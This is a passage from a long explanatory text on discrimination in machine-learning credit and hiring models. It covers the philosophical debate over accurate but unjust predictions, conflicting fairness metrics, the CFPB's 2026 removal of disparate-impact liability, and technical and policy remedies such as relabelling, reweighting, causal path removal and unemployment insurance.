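A lender could escape some of these problems by approving more people, which would give them a chance to build credit and give the lender the outcomes its data lack. But a borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit record than before. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of this trade-off. In their simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score, and defaulting takes away 150. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

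75*p* − 150(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds, so a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose default risk is above 33%. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank makes money only on applicants whose default risk is below 20%.

| Default risk | Expected change in the borrower's score | Does the bank expect a profit? |
|---|---|---|
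| 10% | +53 points | Yes |
| 25% | +19 points | No |
| 40% | −15 points | No |

A bank that cares only about profit will therefore refuse people with risks between 20% and 33%, who would gain on average from a loan. A rule that makes the bank lend more freely will help them, but may also lead it to lend to people with risks above 33%.

Liu and colleagues tested two such rules on 2003 credit scores for Black and white Americans. The first required the bank to approve the same share of each group. When a default cost the bank four times what it gained from a repaid loan, this rule lowered the average score of Black people, because too many of the additional borrowers defaulted. The second rule required the bank to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay, and it did not lower the average. When a default cost ten times the gain, neither rule lowered the average, because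 a bank that cautious approves few risky applicants from any group.

More lending is more likely to help a group if credit scores underestimate how well its members repay. Audits of credit scores make this a stronger argument for lending more to reliable Black borrowers than to Black borrowers as a whole.

The 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions. The model also covers only one round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless, although someone who can't borrow to repair a car may lose their job. Even so, it gives a rough idea of when an applicant would have been better off with the loan. In the earlier postcode example, the lender refused 1,000 people in Eastside whose average default risk was 7.7%. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, approving them would have raised their scores by about 58 points on average. But 77 of them would have defaulted and lost 150 points each, in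 some cases because an employer had fired them without cause.

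## Is an accurate prediction that rests on past injustice still discrimination?

In the postcode example, the lender's model correctly predicted that borrowers in Eastside would default more often than borrowers in Westside. They defaulted more often because employers had fired Black workers unfairly. Everyone could agree that an inaccurate model needed fixing, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a lender that acts on this accurate prediction discriminates, or does anything wrong at all. In the United States, the law on this question changed in 2026.

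### Making an old wrong worse

The legal philosopher Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that acting on an accurate prediction can be wrong. She distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice whose effects appear in accurate data, a distinction similar to the one between label bias and historical bias. She concentrates on the second kind of injustice because she expects the first to fade as data collection improves.

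Her principle is that everyone has a reason not to compound an earlier injustice. People compound an injustice when they treat it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for an action that makes the victim's harm worse. Her clearest example is Amy, who has suffered domestic abuse and wants life insurance. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, and women who leave their abusers are especially at risk. An insurer that charges Amy a price that accurately reflects this risk adds a financial cost to the harm her abuser did.

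The insurer in that example uses the abuse itself as its reason. Lenders and employers usually know only about the effects of an injustice, but Hellman thinks that acting on those effects can also extend the harm. A woman may lack certain skills because her school was underfunded, and an employer that rejects her for lacking them may not know or care why she does. But the employer chose which skills to require, and that choice extends the harm the school did.

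In her lending example, Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him when he looked for work. A lender knows that judging people by income will exclude many Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors and chooses credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit, and the stress of discrimination may have harmed his health. The discrimination may also have made him less likely to marry. The new features bring back much of what the lender wanted to leave out, just as the 17 weak features did in the earlier example after the lender deleted the postcode.

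Hellman thinks compounding an injustice is one reason against a decision, but a lender's need to avoid losses may outweigh it, so lenders need not always approve people like Darnell. She accepts that her principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the cut-off. In Amy's case, she thinks the insurer should charge the ordinary price and recover the cost from all its customers. An insurer that did this alone might lose business to cheaper rivals, so she suggests a law that binds every insurer. Many states have passed such laws to protect abuse victims.

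Lenders could spread the cost of unfair firings across all borrowers in the same way. In the earlier invented example, employers fired 100 of the 2,000 borrowers without cause, which led to 25 extra defaults. If each default costs the lender $5,000, the total is $125,000, or $62.50 per borrower.

### The lender's defence

A lender could reply that it has wronged nobody, since it didn't fire the worker and it estimates every applicant's chance of repaying as accurately as it can. If the firing was illegal, the employer owes the worker compensation. If it was legal but unfair, legislators can change the law or fund better unemployment insurance. A lender that ignores part of the risk makes its other borrowers pay for what the employer did, and some of them are poor or have suffered injustices of their own. Lending to the worker may not even help her, since a default would make her credit worse.

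This argument is a good defence against blame, but it is less convincing about who should bear the cost. Under at-will employment, most employers can legally fire a worker without cause and owe her nothing. When a firing is illegal, the worker still has to prove it. If neither the employer nor the state pays, the cost falls on the worker, who is no more to blame than the lender.

The defence also assumes that the lender knows the worker's true risk. The lender only knows how often people with similar files default, so it may overestimate her risk if the firing merely made her look unreliable. The defence is stronger if the firing made her more likely to miss payments by emptying her savings.

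This is the case on which the two sides really disagree. Hellman can grant that the lender is not responsible for the firing, but she argues that the lender, unlike a bystander, uses the effects of the firing against the worker. Whether this makes the worker worse off depends on what her position is compared with. If the lender refuses the loan, she has no less than she had before she applied, but less than she would have had if nobody had fired her. Hellman's argument depends on the second comparison, and someone who thinks lenders owe strangers only an honest assessment will prefer the first.

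### Eidelson's alternative

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate decisions can be objectionable, but for a different reason. He thinks inequality of a given size does more damage when it follows racial lines. Employers and lenders begin to treat race as a sign of skill or reliability, and people who expect this have less reason to invest in skills. Segregation concentrates the losses in the same neighbourhoods and families. Stigma makes the rest of society less sympathetic and quicker to interpret unclear evidence against the group.

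Eidelson's objection doesn't depend on any error, because accurate selection reproduces this pattern. It would apply even to an employer that could foresee exactly who would do a job best, if the people it chose were disproportionately white and male. He considers this a more plausible moral theory than Hellman's and a better basis for strong anti-discrimination rules. Unlike Hellman, he focuses on what a decision will do to society rather than on how an applicant came to be a bad risk.

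The two arguments often support the same conclusion, but not for every applicant.

| Applicant with a high predicted risk | Hellman: does a refusal compound an injustice? | Eidelson: does a refusal reinforce a racial pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Black worker who defaulted after an unfair firing | Yes | Yes |
| White worker who defaulted after an unfair firing | Yes | No |
| Black worker who defaulted after gambling | Not because of a firing | Yes |
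| Black worker who never lost a job but lives in a postcode with many defaults | Only through another injustice, such as segregation | Yes |

The second row is awkward for Eidelson's argument, which gives no reason to help the white worker even though he suffered the same wrong as the Black worker. The last row is awkward for Hellman's argument, because much of the harm in the postcode example fell on people who had not been fired, and a principle about victims of injustice does not easily explain how the lender wronged them.

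Lenders also rarely know why someone defaulted. Hellman answers that people must act on the best evidence they have, and that injustice is a weaker reason against a decision when it is less likely to be the cause. Discrimination at work probably causes only about 1% to 5% of Black borrowers' mortgage defaults, so it gives lenders little reason to put less weight on a default when they don't know its cause. Other injustices, in schooling, pay or earlier lending, would strengthen that reason. The reason is much stronger if an applicant can show a court judgment that her employer fired her because of her race, and making an exception for her would cost the lender very little.

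Another difficulty is that victims of bad luck can seem to deserve as much consideration as victims of injustice. Hellman imagines a prisoner whose father and brother are also in prison, which makes him statistically more likely to reoffend. His family situation isn't an injustice to him, yet it seems harsh for a parole board to count it against him. Hellman leaves open whether people should avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice. If they should, lenders would also have a reason to discount defaults caused by illness or divorce. Some such event precedes nearly every mortgage default, so lenders could then learn little about risk from default records.

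Hellman's argument therefore works best for individual applicants whose history the lender can check. Eidelson's is better suited to judging a model used to decide thousands of applications, because it doesn't require tracing the cause of each default. Neither argument shows that lenders should ignore defaults altogether.

### Trusting the record, or assuming that groups are alike

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, trace many disputes about fair algorithms to disagreement about what the data mean. A lender may want to know how reliable people are with money, but nobody can observe that directly. The lender's files contain only things like defaults and account balances, so anyone designing a fair procedure has to make an assumption about how those records relate to reliability.

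One assumption, which Friedler and her co-authors call "what you see is what you get", is that the files are a reliable guide. A fair lender then treats people with similar files similarly. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in what matters and any gap in the files comes from how society treated or measured them. In that case, a fair lender approves similar shares of each group. A procedure that is fair under one assumption can be discriminatory under the other, and a lender cannot tell from the files alone which assumption is true.

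The assumption that "we're all equal" was correct in the invented personnel files, because 4% of the workers in each group deserved dismissal, even though employers had dismissed twice as many Black workers. Outside evidence can sometimes support the assumption. For example, Sorkin's comparison of matched workers suggests that differences in how long jobs last are partly due to unequal treatment.

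The invented loan files are harder to classify. The two groups were equally careful with money, and so equally reliable, but they differed in whether they would repay. Friedler and her co-authors allow for a second version of "we're all equal", in which groups may really differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the differences come from things outside people's control. That version fits a default after an unfair firing. But it is a moral position, and a lender that thinks the employer should repair the harm will reject it.

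### Why a model cannot be fair by every measure

People who trust the same data can still disagree about whether a model is fair, because common measures of fairness conflict. A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, made this conflict widely known. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both races. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how both claims could be true.

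For a lender, three quantities matter:

- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- **False negative rate (FNR)** is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.
- **False positive rate (FPR)** is the share of reliable payers whom the lender refuses.

Suppose 12% of Black applicants and 6% of white applicants would default, and a model has the same PPV and FNR for both groups.

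| Invented example | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 120 | 60 |
| Refused | 240 | 120 |
| Refused and would have defaulted | 60 | 30 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 180 | 90 |
| PPV | 25% | 25% |
| FNR | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 20.5% | 9.6% |

The same share of refused applicants would have defaulted in both groups, and the lender refuses half of the would-be defaulters in each. Yet a Black applicant who would have repaid is more than twice as likely to be refused as a white one.

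The general formula follows from counting people. Let *p* be a group's base rate of default. Out of every *N* applicants, *pN* would default, and the lender refuses *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each of these correct refusals, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken refusals by the number of reliable payers, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

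If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups but *p* is not, FPR must differ unless the model's refusals are always right, in which case FPR is zero for both groups.

The lender could try to match the error rates instead. Suppose a better model for Black applicants reduces the mistaken refusals from 180 to 84 while still refusing 60 applicants who would have defaulted. The false positive rate is then about the same for both groups. But 42% of the refused Black applicants would have defaulted, compared with 25% of the refused white applicants. White applicants could complain that the lender refused them at a lower level of risk.

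Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated for both groups, eventual defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and eventual repayers also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. When base rates differ, improving the model therefore won't remove the conflict unless its predictions become perfect.

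Unfair treatment can create the conflict by changing the base rates. In the earlier example, unequal firing raised the default rate of Black borrowers to 8.0%, compared with 6.5% for white borrowers. If a model had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, those base rates would make its false positive rate 25% higher for Black applicants. If employers had treated both groups equally, both base rates would have been 6.5%, and all three measures could have matched.

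Equal error rates, sometimes proposed as the remedy for a biased record, also depend on that record. When a lender refuses a worker who would default after an unfair firing, the refusal counts as correct. Each group's approval rate is the only measure discussed here that does not depend on recorded defaults, but it also does not account for who can repay.

### What US credit law used to require

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to recognise disparate impact under the name "effects test". If a practice harmed one group more than others, the lender could defend it by showing that it met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well in a less harmful way.

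Eidelson distinguishes weaker and stronger rules of this kind. A weaker rule lets a business keep a practice with unequal effects if the practice best serves its ordinary goals. A stronger rule also requires the benefit to the business to be large enough to justify the harm. The old credit rule was closer to the weaker kind. In the postcode example, refusing Eastside cut the lender's default rate from 7.25% to 6.8%, so under that rule someone challenging the policy would have had to find a less harmful method that worked about as well.

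So even under the old rule, an accurate model was not illegal just because it reproduced past injustice. The effects test mainly gave lenders a reason to look for alternatives. In *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), consumer advocates described several cases in which they believed the test had made lenders' practices fairer.

### Why the bureau dropped the effects test

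The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule of April 2026 removed the test. Neutral criteria are now illegal only if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender "designed or applied" them intending to help or harm people on that basis. A lender that picks postcodes to exclude Black applicants would still break the law, but a lender whose model learns to avoid lending in Eastside, without anyone intending it, would not. It is less clear whether a lender would break the law by continuing to use a postcode after discovering that it predicts default only because it tracks race.

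The CFPB's main reason, given in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), is the Act's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as intentions, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and employment law similarly refers to actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The bureau found no such language in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

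The original effects test relied on congressional reports from 1975 and 1976. The Senate report said courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and mentioned *Griggs*, the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment. The CFPB accepts that the reports support the test but gives more weight to the text Congress enacted.

The bureau also argues that the test could defeat the Act's purpose, because lenders that fear a lawsuit may consider race when they design their policies, or may abandon a new policy that would have expanded credit. It adds that the test may burden developers and users of AI, and that pressure to balance outcomes by race raises constitutional concerns. The bureau's decision followed an April 2025 executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

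### The objections

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Many opponents thought that the test mattered most for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The bureau replied that lenders still may not use neutral policies as a pretext for discrimination, and that any remaining gap in protection was Congress's choice. This reply does not help an applicant who is rejected because of patterns in a model that nobody at the lender chose.

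The most serious objection to the bureau's reading of the Act's wording comes from *Inclusive Communities* itself. Much like the credit law, the section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans and similar transactions forbids discrimination "because of" race and doesn't mention effects. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that this section covers disparate impact. The bureau responds that the Court explained this holding only briefly, and that other parts of the housing law suggest that it covers disparate impact. For example, an exemption for property appraisers would have been unnecessary if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The credit law has exemptions too, but the bureau reads them as permitting things that would otherwise be intentional discrimination, such as asking about age.

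Opponents also pointed to the Act's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. That seems to imply some violations are unintentional. The bureau replied that the provision may refer to different degrees of intent, including recklessness. This is possible, but the opponents' reading is at least as natural.

Courts have not settled whether the credit law allows disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. One federal appeals court accepted such claims in 1982 and another did in 1987, but the Supreme Court later vacated the second decision for other reasons. Two more appeals courts assumed that the claims were allowed without deciding whether they were. The CFPB points out that neither court that accepted the claims analysed the law's text.

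The practical effects are uncertain as well. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), notes that the bureau expected lenders to save on compliance but had no data to show how much. The bureau acknowledged that some consumers might have weaker legal protection or more difficulty getting credit.

### Where the rule stands now

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Urban League's lawsuit against it is before the federal district court in Massachusetts. According to Rouzer, the lawsuit also challenges two other changes in the rule: a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying and new limits on special credit programmes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the lawsuit as the second against the rule.

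A judge could still disagree with the bureau and conclude that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts decide for themselves what a statute means. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

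Regulation B used to let a for-profit lender reserve a special credit programme for people of a particular race if they would otherwise probably be refused credit or get worse terms. The new rule forbids for-profit lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. But a lender may still consider any information that it doesn't use to discriminate on a forbidden ground, and having been unfairly fired isn't one. A lender that wants to correct for past injustice could therefore follow Hellman and make allowances for workers of any race who can show that they were unfairly fired. If it followed Eidelson and favoured Black applicants directly, it would probably break the law.

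### Other laws that still apply

Intentional discrimination remains illegal for every kind of credit. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, but it does not cover ordinary credit cards or unsecured personal loans.

Disparate impact also remains part of federal employment law, so the claims in *Mobley v. Workday* could go ahead. Enforcement now depends more on private plaintiffs because federal agencies have withdrawn from such cases. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

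States can fill some of the gap. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and employment. Massachusetts had already pursued one lender, Earnest, over its model and reached a settlement.

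State rules also face challenges. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI for credit scoring and for screening job applicants as high-risk, and requires developers of these systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this requirement until December 2, 2027.

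## What can be changed in the data, the model or the world?

A developer that finds discrimination in its training data still has to decide what to change. If the label is wrong, the developer can choose a better one or try to correct it. If the label accurately records a loan default that resulted from unfair treatment, there is no error to correct. The lender can instead make its model's predictions differ from the recorded outcomes, or someone can keep the unfair treatment from leading to default.

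### Choosing a better label

The best-documented success involves a US hospital algorithm that predicted how much would be spent on patients, although hospitals wanted to know how much care they needed. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted spending about equally well for both groups. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the extra-care programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, the health system spent on average $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient.

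The researchers then trained new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% of patients when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The patients selected by chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those selected by cost, so an insurer that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would be worse off with the chronic-condition label. Some healthier white patients would also lose their places.

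These results are a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the widely quoted rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. That rise comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones based on their actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available when a real prediction is made.

Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those the new model predicted to be sickest would have made it 26.9%.

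The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The new label doesn't give Black patients better access to ordinary care, and it may still miss people with undiagnosed illnesses.

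An employer could make a similar change by predicting who makes mistakes instead of who is dismissed, using work that it checked equally often for everyone. It would have to pay for the checks, and it could not check the work of people it fired years ago.

### Correcting a label without reviewing each case

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2020) proposes a less laborious method for employers that can't review old cases. It leaves every label as it is but changes how much each case counts in training.

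In the invented personnel files, employers had dismissed 120 of 1,000 Black workers and 60 of 1,000 white workers. Suppose the company assumes that both groups deserved dismissal equally often. The method then works as follows:

1. The company trains a model and compares its predictions for the two groups.
2. If the model predicts more dismissals for Black workers, the company reduces the weight of Black workers who were dismissed and increases the weight of those who were kept.
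3. It retrains the model and repeats the process until the predicted rates match.

In this example, the process ends when each dismissed Black worker counts 0.47 times as much as a Black worker who was kept. The 120 dismissals then count as about 56, so the weighted dismissal rate for Black workers is 56 / (56 + 880), or 6%, the same as the rate for white workers.

The result is equal but still incorrect, because only 4% of each group deserved dismissal. The method also gives all 120 fired Black workers the same reduced weight, because it can't distinguish the 40 fired for cause from the 80 fired unfairly.

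Jiang and Nachum prove that their weights recover the true labels under two main assumptions. The first is that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness rule, which here means equal dismissal rates. The second is that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the overall amount of bias allows. In practice, the second assumption means that the bias affects all the Black workers in the same way. If one prejudiced supervisor made all 80 unfair firings, the weights would correct too little in that supervisor's department and too much everywhere else.

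In their clearest test, the researchers relabelled a fifth of the pictures in a training set of handwritten digits as "2". A model trained on the corrupted labels identified 88.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 97.0% for the reweighted model and 97.9% for one trained on the true labels. But the researchers had given the method the true share of 2s, which was 10%. An employer has no equivalent figure for how many workers of each race deserved dismissal.

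The loss in accuracy varies widely. On German credit records, reweighting reduced the gap in favourable predictions from 7.7 percentage points to 1.4 and raised the error rate only from 24.9% to 25.2%. On US crime data, the gap fell from 42 points to 1, but the error rate rose from 12% to 30%. Both error rates are measured against the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, some of the predictions newly counted as errors may be correct.

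A lender that used this method on its default records would change the weight of true outcomes. It would predict a default rate of 6.5% for Black borrowers, when the actual rate would be 8.0%. Using race to set the weights may also be illegal in the United States.

### Removing the effect of unfair firing from a prediction

More accurate predictions do not correct historical bias. In the audit of an online lender, a model that used race was better calibrated but would have approved fewer Black applicants. Causal methods instead try to remove only the part of a prediction that comes from unfair treatment.

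An analyst first draws a diagram of what causes what. One arrow might run from race to dismissal, because employers treat Black workers differently, and another from dismissal to default. Other arrows might connect race and default through family wealth or schooling. The analyst then decides which paths are unfair. If only the path through dismissal is unfair, the model should predict the risk of default that each Black applicant would have if employers fired them as rarely as white workers and everything else stayed the same.

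In the invented example, 6% of the Black borrowers would then lose their jobs instead of 12%, and their predicted default risk would be

0.06 × 0.30 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 6.5%.

The lender would expect 130 defaults among its 2,000 borrowers but get 145. At $5,000 each, the 15 extra defaults would cost $75,000, or $37.50 per borrower if the lender passed the cost on to everyone. The lender would therefore need two predictions for each Black applicant. It could use 6.5% to decide whether to lend, but would have to use 8.0% to work out how much to set aside for losses.

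In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2025), Plečko and Bareinboim measure how much removing each path reduces a model's accuracy. The reduction attributed to a path can depend on the order of removal, so they average it over the possible orders. In their tests on several real data sets, removing paths almost always made predictions less accurate.

Other researchers have reported that requiring fairness barely reduces accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that those studies often used a weaker requirement than the causal test, such as equal error rates, which a perfect predictor would satisfy. A perfect predictor of default would still fail the causal test, because it would correctly predict the defaults that unfair firings caused.

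A small loss of accuracy can also hide a larger financial loss. In the invented example, removing the path through dismissal increases the average squared error by less than 0.2% compared with a model that uses race, yet the lender has about 12% more defaults than it expected. The error barely changes because default is so hard to predict that a shift of 1.5 points has little effect on this measure.

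### Why the data can't settle the causal diagram

The same records can fit different diagrams. Suppose a lender somehow learns that 12% of its Black borrowers and 6% of its white borrowers lost their jobs, and that 30% of those people defaulted, compared with 5% of everyone else. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **Job loss causes default.** Employers treat Black workers unfairly, and losing a wage makes people miss payments. Removing the path through dismissal lowers the predicted risk for Black borrowers by 1.5 points.
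- **Poor health causes both.** More Black borrowers are ill, and illness makes people lose their jobs and also leaves them with medical bills that would have made them default anyway. Removing the path through dismissal changes nothing.

Both explanations produce identical records, so training on more records of the same kind would not show which is right. Plečko and Bareinboim assume that the data contain no such hidden common cause, which they acknowledge may be a limitation. Outside evidence can help distinguish the two explanations. Gerardi and colleagues found about the same rise in mortgage default when they counted only layoffs, plant closures and similar job losses, which supports the first explanation.

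Analysts can also disagree about where a feature belongs in the diagram. Plečko and Bareinboim give the postcode as an example of a feature that race does not influence, but in a segregated American city, race has influenced where people live. An analyst who moved the postcode elsewhere in the diagram could get a different answer about how much of its effect to remove.

Even a correct diagram doesn't show which paths are unfair. Chockler and Halpern discuss a state government that prefers graduates of prestigious universities when it hires budget analysts, because those graduates have done best in the past. The preference excludes more Black applicants. A regulator must decide whether to allow it, and Chockler and Halpern think this may ultimately be a question for ethicists and society. They call a lending system fair if changing an applicant's race would never change the decision while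 the allowed features stayed the same. Under that definition, if the regulator allows lenders to use savings, a system can refuse a worker whose savings ran out after an unfair firing and still count as fair.

One path is easier for a lender to deal with because it runs through the lender's own decisions. Larger or longer loans can be harder to repay, so the terms a lender offers can affect the defaults it later records. *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kanubala, Valera and Gupta, 2024) examined this in the German credit data, where men had received larger and longer loans than women. It estimated that giving women the terms they would have received as men would lower their odds of repaying by 9%.

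That study concerns gender and relies on a simple linear model of what causes what. But the same problem could arise if a lender offered Black borrowers worse terms and then treated the resulting defaults as evidence that they were risky. The lender could fix this by offering better terms and giving up some interest income. It would not need to know why people lost their jobs, but better terms would not undo the effects of a firing.

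### Searching for an equally accurate model

A lender may be able to reduce a racial gap in refusals without making any claim about its causes. Many models can predict default about equally well from the same data while refusing different people. In an earlier example, a lender refused 240 of 1,000 Black applicants and 120 of 1,000 white applicants, including 90 of the 180 people who would have defaulted. Suppose another model refuses 200 Black applicants and 160 white applicants, again including 90 of those who would have defaulted. The lender makes just as many loans and has just as many defaults, so it loses nothing, but 40 more white applicants are refused.

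Hurlin and colleagues found that such alternatives can be easy to create. They took credit models that treated men and women unequally and, without retraining them, gave every applicant the same value for one feature. This could be enough for a model to pass their fairness tests while keeping its overall accuracy. Some of the features responsible were only weakly correlated with gender, so a lender that looked only for obvious proxies would have missed them.

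They also found that the settings a developer chooses before training can strongly affect a model's fairness. A lender that chooses those settings for accuracy alone may accidentally end up with an unfair model. But passing a statistical test does not prove that a gap is zero, and results for gender may not carry over to race.

The search works only if there is an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. In the postcode example there was none, because all of the single feature's predictive power came from its link with race. The search also leaves the groups' actual default rates unchanged. Outside mortgage lending, lenders have less legal reason to look for alternatives now that the effects test is gone.

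### Using bank accounts to show recovery

A credit report can show a missed payment for years after the borrower has found another job. Hiding such records can hurt the people it is meant to help, as some bans on employers' credit checks seem to have hurt Black job-seekers. Lenders could instead add newer information, such as whether wages are arriving in the applicant's bank account and whether the balance is growing.

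Suppose 100 applicants have an old default. Sixty have worked steadily since and have a 6% risk of defaulting again, while the other 40 are still struggling and have a 16% risk. A lender that sees only the old default estimates a 10% risk for each of them and refuses everyone because its cut-off is 8%. A lender that also sees their bank accounts can approve the 60 who have recovered. It gains 60 profitable customers but pays for the data, and the applicants give up some privacy.

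There is good evidence that bank data help to predict default in general. Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Models in Credit*, cite studies in which account activity improved predictions. They also describe European rules that have let customers share payment records with other companies since 2018. But better predictions overall don't guarantee fairer ones. Their own analysis of more than 100,000 small loans in Spain covered gender, age, marital status and children, but not race. They found that a model could look fair for each of these characteristics separately and still be unfair to people with particular combinations of them.

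Bank data can also hurt a worker who has just been unfairly fired. Her credit report won't reflect the job loss until she misses a payment, but her bank account shows immediately that her wages have stopped. If Black workers take longer to find new jobs, their accounts will take longer to show a recovery. Bank data are therefore most useful to people who have had time to recover from an unfair firing.

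### Replacing lost wages

The remaining remedies change what happens to workers without changing the model. Unemployment insurance can keep people who lose their jobs from defaulting on their loans, and it doesn't require anyone to know which firings were unfair.

*Positive Externalities of Social Insurance* (Hsu, Matsa and Melzer, 2014) found that laid-off homeowners missed fewer mortgage payments when their state raised its maximum unemployment benefit, while homeowners who had kept their jobs showed no such change. The study used the large differences between states' benefits. In 2011, the most a laid-off worker could collect in regular benefits was about $28,000 in Massachusetts and $6,000 in Mississippi.

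The American Economic Association's *Home security* (2018), a summary of the published version of the study, reports that an extra $3,600 in maximum unemployment benefits prevented 13% of the rise in mortgage delinquency that normally follows a layoff. The researchers estimated that the federal extension of benefits during the Great Recession prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures, two-thirds more than the two main federal programmes for struggling homeowners combined.

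Kessler (2019), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*, gives good reason to doubt the size of these effects. Many states tie their maximum benefit to average wages by law, as 32 did in 2003. Benefits therefore tend to rise when a state's economy is doing well, and laid-off workers miss fewer payments then anyway. Hsu and colleagues had looked for a link between benefits and state economies and found none, but Kessler found one using largely the same data. When he adjusted for it, the estimated effect of regular benefits fell by nearly 65% and that of the federal extensions by more than 40%. Neither estimate remained statistically significant, although both were too imprecise to rule out a real effect.

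The much larger unemployment benefits paid during the Covid-19 pandemic provide another test. The federal government added $600 a week at first and $300 later, and extended benefits to people who normally don't qualify, such as independent contractors. Many workers on low or middle wages received more than their old pay. *Unemployment Insurance as a Financial Stabilizer* (Flamang and Kancherla, 2022) used credit records to measure how closely missed debt payments followed unemployment in each county. The link weakened by 50% for car loans and 66% for credit cards.

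Other pandemic aid could have weakened the link, so Flamang and Kancherla looked at the 26 states that ended the extra payments early, in the summer of 2021. The link then strengthened by about as much as it had weakened. The researchers argue that governors ended the payments mainly because of political beliefs about benefits rather than their states' economic conditions, which makes Kessler's objection less of a problem here. They estimate that the expanded benefits prevented about 59% of the months of delinquency that would otherwise have occurred. This figure is rough because it assumes that the old link would have held at the extreme unemployment rates of 2020.

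These estimates give an idea of how far benefits could shrink the gap in the invented example, where 30% of people who lose their jobs default, compared with 5% of everyone else.

| Share of the rise in default that benefits prevent | Default rate after job loss | Gap between Black and white borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 1.5 points |
| 5% (the published estimate, reduced by 65%) | 29% | 1.4 points |
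| 13% (the published estimate) | 27% | 1.3 points |
| 60% (close to the pandemic estimate) | 15% | 0.6 points |

Halving the default rate after job loss, from 30% to 15%, would cut the gap from 1.5 points to 0.6, but that would probably take benefits on the scale of the pandemic programmes. An ordinary increase in benefits would leave most of the gap in place.

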